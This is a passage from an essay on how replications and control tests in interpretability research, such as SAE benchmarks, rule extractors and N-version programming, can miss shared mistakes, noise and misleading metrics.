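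C4.5Rule-PANE needed large sets of rules to achieve its fidelity. On a census dataset, it agreed with the network on 97.9% of inputs but used 1,152 rules with an average of 16.5 conditions each. TREPAN, which builds a decision tree, agreed on 90.0% with nine rules. No method was best on all eight metrics, although C4.5Rule-PANE was reliably the most faithful of the methods as the researchers ran them.

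All 15 repeats used the same limits. To save computing time, Vilone and Longo stopped TREPAN's trees from growing beyond a size of 15. TREPAN never returned more than nine rules, and it returned exactly nine on six datasets, which suggests that the cap often limited the trees. On a dataset of capital-letter images with 26 classes, TREPAN's fidelity was 14.8%, compared with 79.8% for C4.5Rule-PANE. Fifteen wins out of fifteen rule out luck as the explanation, but not the cap. The experiment would have to be repeated with larger trees to find out how much of the lead is due to the cap.

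### Five datasets or 113

Using more datasets also makes the average score steadier. The SAEBench audit provides a rough test of this, because ordinary sparse probing uses five datasets and sae-probes uses 113. With a single latent, the standard deviation over the five scoring seeds was 0.009 for sparse probing and 0.001 for sae-probes, so the smallest reliable difference fell from 0.035 to 0.004. The choice of Matryoshka variant explained 5% of the variation in the sparse-probing score and 27% in the sae-probes score.

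If the noise were independent between datasets, averaging over 113 datasets instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$. The actual factor was about nine with one latent but only about 1.5 with five latents, though both figures are imprecise because the standard deviations are rounded. The sae-probes evaluation also tunes its classifiers by cross-validation, which probably removes some noise as well. Chanin recommends both changes for the other metrics.

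### New code and the diagonal lines

Chanin also compared his average scores for one SAE with those published by SAEBench's developers, and all but one matched to within 0.012. This suggests that his set-up was sound, but any mistake in the SAEBench code would have affected both sets of scores. Finding such a mistake usually requires writing new code, or at least reading the old code as closely as if rewriting it.

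A replication of early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how this can happen. The original researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size (the number of latents) and sparsity penalty, and displayed the results as heat maps. The maps had conspicuous diagonal lines, which could have been taken for a law relating the right penalty to dictionary size.

The replicators noticed that each line followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to penalty. They traced this to the loss function, which divided the penalty by the dictionary size $n$:

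$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n} \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the penalty was divided by the number of latents, an SAE with 512 latents and $\lambda = 1$ had the same effective penalty as one with 2,048 latents and $\lambda = 4$. When the replicators removed this division, the diagonal lines became vertical, so the same $\lambda$ suited a wide range of SAE sizes.

The division would have biased a comparison of dictionary sizes at a fixed $\lambda$, because the larger dictionaries would have had a weaker penalty. It wasn't a bug, though, since researchers can scale a penalty however they like. The replicators' own code apparently made the same division at first, so their early results contained the lines too. Rewriting code exposes such a choice only if the person rewriting it chooses differently or checks the choice's effect.

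The replication confirmed the original work's main findings, including that SAEs can recover many more features than the activations have dimensions. So the code produced the heat map's pattern, but the main findings did not depend on that code.

### Changing one thing at a time

If a researcher changes the code and the data together and gets a different result, she can't tell which change caused it. In *Reproduce, Replicate, Reevaluate*, Werner, Layaïda and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers first reproduce the result with the original code and data, then replicate it with new code on the same data, and finally re-evaluate the method on new data.

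They tried this on KENN, a method that adds logical rules to a neural network. The task was to sort scientific papers into six subject areas, and the rules were that a paper has the same subject as the papers it cites. KENN's inventors had claimed that it was more accurate than the network alone, with a larger gain when there was less training data. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

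| Share of data used for training | Published | Original code, rerun | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| 25% | 7.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The rerun supported both claims. With the new code, KENN still beat the network alone at every training size, but the gain no longer shrank steadily as the training data increased.

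The new code was hard to match to the old. The published papers gave only some of the settings, so Werner and colleagues had to recover others from the source code and the software library's defaults. They replaced random numbers with fixed values and checked whether each component gave the same output in both versions. These checks showed that TensorFlow, used in the original, and PyTorch, used in the new version, set the starting weights of an ordinary layer differently by default.

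The replicators left open why the second claim failed. Their reimplementation may have been at fault, or the claim may have been too vague to test, since the inventors had given no exact procedure for it. In the published results for the two smallest training sizes, KENN's accuracy varied four to seven times as much between runs in the new version as in the old. This suggests that some remaining difference between the programs made training less reliable in the new one, but it doesn't show which program is closer to the method its inventors described.

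The results on new data were mixed. KENN beat the network alone on the Cora dataset with both versions of the code, but gave no consistent gain on the larger Pubmed dataset with either. Because the two versions agreed on Pubmed, a coding error in one of them probably doesn't explain the lack of a consistent gain. Poor tuning could still explain it, because Werner and colleagues deliberately kept the settings from the first dataset.

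The same order works for interpretability studies. *Competition of Mechanisms* examined how language models choose between facts they have learned and false statements in the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran its experiments on two of the original models, GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model, before extending them to Llama 3.1 8B. Rerunning them took some work because the code was spread over several branches and many scripts needed significant changes before they ran properly.

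Replicators can't always change one thing at a time. Those who replicated Feature-Guided Analysis, for example, had to change the code, the networks and the data at once.

### What a failed replication shows

When a replication fails, either something that changed between the two studies affects the result, or one of the results was due to chance. The failure doesn't show which study was wrong, and both may be right about different things.

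Replications fail by chance more often than people tend to expect. If a study finds a gap that is only just significant, and the true gap is exactly that size, a replication with the same sample size has only about a 50% chance of getting a significant result.

If two programs disagree for reasons other than chance, the bug may well be in the newer one. Suppose the original code has a 5% chance of containing a bug that changes the ranking, and a hurried reimplementation has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the bugs are independent and the two versions disagree whenever exactly one of them has a bug. Then the bug is in the reimplementation in about 83% of disagreements.

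Agreement is more informative in this example. Even if two bugs always produced the same wrong ranking, agreement would reduce the chance of a bug in the original from 5% to about 1.3%. This benefit disappears if the second program contains code copied from the first, or if both programmers follow the same error in the published description.

A recent attempt to replicate a well-known finding about language models shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for a different word, the rhyme changed, but only if they did this at the line break.

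Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the test on four small open models. He found features using six publicly available cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that can feed into several layers of the model. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme he tested, the intervention worked at only one position, as in the original. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. This fits a model that picks its rhyme just before producing it.

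The two studies differed in several ways. The open models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the transcoders have far fewer features. Jacopin also had to select features differently, by looking for those that push the model towards a rhyming word, which could miss features that represent a plan. The original study did not report how strongly it intervened. Such details can greatly affect the result. In one combination, swapping a single feature for another changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

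He then tested one of the explanations, that the plan was there but the transcoders had missed it. If so, replacing all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme should still change the rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, so the transcoders are probably not the main reason for the failure.

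That leaves the size of the models as a plausible explanation. Jacopin cites a 2026 study by Hanna and Ameisen that did reproduce rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, the family that includes two of his four models, and argued that planning emerges as models grow. He describes his result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation. This seems right, since finding an error in the original study would require examining the original model and its transcoder, and he used neither in his experiments.

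## What replication cannot rule out, and which tests can

Ten replications that agree are good evidence that a result is not due to chance, but all ten may contain the same mistake. The more correlated their errors are, the less evidence each one adds.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose a researcher measures the gap between two methods in $n$ replications. The error in replication $i$ is $e_i = s + u_i$, where $s$ is common to all the replications and $u_i$ is specific to one. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $s$ accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance. Averaging divides the variance of the specific part by $n$ and does nothing to the common part:

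$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

The standard deviation of the average therefore never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. The table shows its value for $\sigma = 0.05$.

| Replications | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
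| No limit | 0 | 0.016 | 0.035 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of replications is worth only two independent ones.

Now suppose the researcher runs the comparison on ten datasets with one faulty library, and that $\rho = 0.5$. She will probably judge her precision from how much the ten results differ, but the common error moves all ten by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their differences. She will calculate a standard error of about 0.011 when the real one is 0.037, and her 95% confidence interval will contain the true gap only about half the time. She also can't estimate $\rho$ from these ten results, because that would require results from other libraries.

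A faulty library can shift some results more than others. Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on one set of hand-built networks and 0.002 on trained ones. A binding hyperparameter cap also tends to lower scores more on difficult datasets. If a cap lowers one method's score by 10 points on average, testing on more datasets will give a more precise estimate of the gap between methods under the cap, but that gap will still be off by 10 points.

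### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Writing new code should reduce the correlation but may not remove it. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical software in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. The technique works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

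Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

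The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. To work out how often several should fail together by chance, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

$$P_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{27}(1 - p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{27} \frac{P_0\,p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

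and the probability that two or more fail is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations too many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than this average suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed all of them too. The Irvine program failed 936 tests in total, so the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3 if the two programs had failed independently.

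About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. This is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson had used an earlier experiment to remove ambiguities from the specification, so they did not blame it. They think some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places.

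A shared misconception doesn't always cause a joint failure, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, yet it made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times. Presumably the rest of the code differed enough that rounding caused errors on different inputs.

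Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately. The original paper draws a fairly cautious conclusion from one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. It concludes that systems combining several versions may be less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently, not that such systems are useless.

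### What research programs share

Programs for interpretability research usually have more in common than the students' programs did. Two groups that follow Anthropic's misprinted formula for an SAE's starting weights will both get the wrong weights. Two groups may also use the same library, or one may have copied the other's default settings because the paper didn't list them. Often both download the same scoring code.

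On the other hand, the students' programs had passed 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Most research code gets much less testing, so it probably still contains many simple mistakes, such as a wrong index, that a second programmer would be unlikely to repeat. The correlation in research code could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment, and nobody seems to have measured it.

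Agreement between two implementations is much less reassuring if their bugs are even moderately correlated. In the earlier example of a hurried reimplementation, agreement lowered the chance of a bug in the original code from 5% to about 1.3%, assuming independent bugs. If the reimplementation repeats half of the original's bugs, agreement lowers that chance only to 3.1%.

Language models make it easy to generate many versions of a program from one specification, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people who have started doing so. A researcher could have a model write five reimplementations of a baseline in an afternoon. But if the same model writes all five, it will probably misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification the same way each time, so five matching programs may be little better evidence than one. Versions written by different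 models, or by a person and a model, would be a better check.

### When every replication uses the same metric

Replicating a result with new code and new datasets won't reveal a misleading metric if every team uses that metric to score its explanations. In the SAEBench audit, Chanin found serious problems with TPP and SCR, two metrics that measure how removing some of an SAE's latents affects classifiers. SCR tests whether this removes a bias from a classifier.

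He trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout training. When the tests removed 50 or more latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training for all four SAEs. Even at SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the SCR score fell for two of the four.

The TPP score with 500 latents removed was nonetheless quite repeatable, with a mean of 0.345 and a standard deviation of 0.010 over five scoring seeds. Several teams could therefore get almost the same score and all be misled by it.

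If a score falls as an SAE trains, the metric could be wrong or the SAE could be getting worse in some respect. To help tell which, Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He trained 35 SAEs and compared each metric's ranking with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. For SCR, the rank correlation was +0.65 with 10 latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so with 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score lower.

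TPP's correlation with the true directions was −0.03 with 10 latents removed and +0.60 with 500 removed. But with 500 removed, its correlation with how accurately the latents detected features was −0.49. Even when the correct answer is known, researchers still have to decide whether they care about matching the true directions or detecting features accurately.

### A perfect SAE and some broken ones

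A direct way to test a metric is to use it to score an explanation known to be perfect. Chanin built an SAE, which he calls an oracle, from 4,096 true features and their exact activations. At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

A perfect SAE may store a biasing feature in only one or two latents, so a test that removes ten would also remove eight or nine unrelated to the bias. The harm would grow with the number of latents removed, which could explain why the correlation becomes negative. This is a guess, but a researcher could check it by removing only the latents that carry the biasing feature.

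Chanin also tested the opposite case with deliberately damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent was active at the right times but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. In another, he replaced the weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents about the same.

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
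|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL "disentangle" | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to the first three metrics, because they use only the latents' activations and ignore the decoder. A researcher whose code mixed up the decoder's columns would get normal scores on all three. The last column also helps in judging other results, because it shows that random weights are enough to reach a probing accuracy of 0.74. Someone who expects a useless SAE to score 0.5 might mistake that for modest success.

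SCR and TPP did well on this test, although the difference for TPP is less certain because the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029. A metric can therefore separate a working SAE from a ruined one and still put working SAEs in the wrong order. Researchers need damaged controls to test the bottom of the scale and the oracle to test the top.

Oracles require a known right answer, so they can't be used on real language models. Damaged controls can be used on any model, but the damage is much larger than most real differences between methods.

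### Random baselines

A more demanding control is to train an SAE while keeping part of it random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) does this in three ways. The first freezes the decoder at its random initial directions. The second freezes the encoder at its random initial weights, so training can adjust only the decoder and each latent's activation threshold. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the decoder's directions move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

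If a metric measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, fully trained SAEs should easily beat these baselines. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, where "causal editing" refers to the RAVEL test.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
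| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and automated descriptions of latents (0.87 against 0.90). However, the probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither did well on both tasks.

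"Match" is also too strong for many of the individual results. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 probing and editing comparisons, even with only three seeds each.

The results also depend on which part of the SAE was random. Sparse probing and automated descriptions don't use the decoder, as the shuffled SAE showed. Both decoder baselines had a fully trained encoder, so their good scores on these metrics are not very surprising. The relevant baseline here is the frozen encoder, which did clearly worse. It scored 0.083 lower than the trained SAE on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

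For causal editing, the strongest baseline was the soft-frozen decoder, which has a lot of room to learn. A direction $w$ that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $w_0$ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $w_0$. Training can choose $v$ to point almost exactly along a real feature, which gives $w$ a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of getting within 0.8 of a given feature, but 0.6 may be plenty for editing. When the decoder was fully frozen, the editing score fell to 0.554.

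The study better supports its more modest conclusion that good scores on these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. If replacing a random encoder with a trained one adds only about 0.08 to the probing score, a gain of 0.01 from a new design is not clear evidence that it has learned better features.

Researchers can also randomize the model being explained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly with larger models, descriptions of the SAE latents scored about as well as they did for the trained models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

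An SAE could still be describing a random network correctly, because text has structure of its own and the network may preserve much of it. The latents from the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features, but the description score didn't reflect this difference.

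A random baseline can show that a high score doesn't require learned features, but it can't show which of two trained SAEs is better, or even that either is bad.

### Models with a known explanation

When the correct explanation of an artificial model is known, researchers can check a method against it without relying on other researchers' code or on a proxy metric. XAI-Units exposed the DeepLIFT error this way. The main question is whether results on artificial models apply to real ones.

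Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a "lower-bound test". Most SAEs are based on the assumption that a model's activations are sums of feature directions. This is true by construction in SynthSAEBench, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where it may not be true. That inference holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real data in other ways, such as how much the features overlap. Success on the synthetic data also doesn't imply success on a real model.

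They also argue that results on the benchmark transfer to real language models, because it reproduces several patterns known from those models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction on both SAEBench and the synthetic data. This is encouraging, but part of the evidence for the real-model patterns comes from SAEBench, whose metrics are noisy and in two cases misleading.

A different design did better on another synthetic dataset. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while Matryoshka SAEs and two other designs recovered only 7% to 9%. In SynthSAEBench, many features form hierarchies, which suit the Matryoshka design. Which design scores best can therefore depend on the choice of synthetic data, as it can with real datasets.

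The TopK advantage didn't clearly carry over to a real model. On Gemma-2-2B, partly random SAEs were about as competitive with their trained counterparts for TopK as for other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's lead was an artefact of the synthetic data. That may be right, but the scores on Gemma came from the same metrics that the study shows to be weak, so they can't show which design recovers more real features.

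Researchers can partly address this by changing the synthetic data and checking whether the conclusion still holds. When Chanin did this, SCR's correlation with the true directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 at SCR's standard setting. He treats this as further evidence against SCR. But each new version of the data had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation based on five items is very imprecise. The negative result at 500 latents removed is much stronger evidence because it used 35 SAEs.

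### Two programs on identical inputs

If two implementations of a method explain the same model on the same inputs, with the same settings and random numbers, their outputs should agree to within rounding error. Comparing these outputs directly is a better test than comparing final scores, because errors can cancel out in an average. It also doesn't require knowing the right explanation.

Knight and Leveson made their version of this test more sensitive by checking intermediate results. Each program's only real output was a decision about whether to launch, but they recorded a failure if any of 241 values was wrong. For an attribution method, the equivalent would be to compare the multipliers at every layer as well as the final scores. They also gave all the programmers the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because an earlier experiment had recorded harmless rounding differences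 as failures.

A test can catch a fault only if its inputs trigger it. One student's function failed to set its result on one path through the code, which caused only 607 failures in a million tests. A check with 200 random inputs would have had an 11% chance of exposing it. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a fraction $f$ of inputs, a researcher needs about $3/f$ random inputs, or roughly 5,000 in this case. Choosing awkward inputs, such as features that cancel each other or inputs equal to the baseline, will usually find faults faster.

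If two programs give different results, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, and they can agree because they share a mistake. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Interpretability researchers don't need that level of reliability, but they still can't measure the correlation between faults with only two programs.

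### Raising a cap on one dataset

If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, a cap may be binding, but only a run with a higher cap shows how much it matters. This run doesn't have to cover the whole study. If computing time is proportional to the cap, raising it tenfold on all 15 datasets takes as much computing time as 150 of the original runs, while raising it on one dataset takes as much as ten.

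Raising the size limit is most informative on the dataset where the limit probably does the most harm. In the comparison of rule extractors by Vilone and Longo, that would be the images of capital letters. The limit seems to have kept TREPAN to at most nine rules. Each rule predicts one letter, so nine rules can predict at most nine of the 26. If TREPAN still trailed badly with a much higher limit, the original limit would be an unlikely explanation for its low fidelity on this dataset. If it caught up, the researchers would have to raise the limit on the other datasets too.

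Heap and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens, then repeated some of the experiments with a billion and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the random and trained models looked alike because the SAEs were trained too briefly.

A test on one dataset can't show that a hyperparameter cap is harmless on every dataset, because a cap that doesn't affect scores on an easy task may lower them on a harder one. Even a raised cap may be too low. If the capped method's score is still rising quickly at the new limit, the gap between the methods remains uncertain.

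### What each replication and test can detect

In the table, "yes" means the check would normally reveal the problem if done well, and "partly" means it would only in favorable cases. For instance, testing on new datasets can hint at a bug or a cap if its effect varies a lot between datasets. Unequal tuning has no column because exposing it requires a new search that gives each method a fair budget.

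| Check | Noise | Bug in one program | Mistake common to all programs | Implementation choice | Unusual explained model | Binding cap | Misleading metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | yes | no | no | no | partly | no | no |
| New datasets | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | no |
| New code | no | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Two programs on identical inputs | no | yes | partly | partly | no | no | no |
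| Model with a known explanation | no | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Oracle and damaged controls | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Random baselines | no | partly | partly | no | no | no | partly |
| Higher cap on one dataset | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
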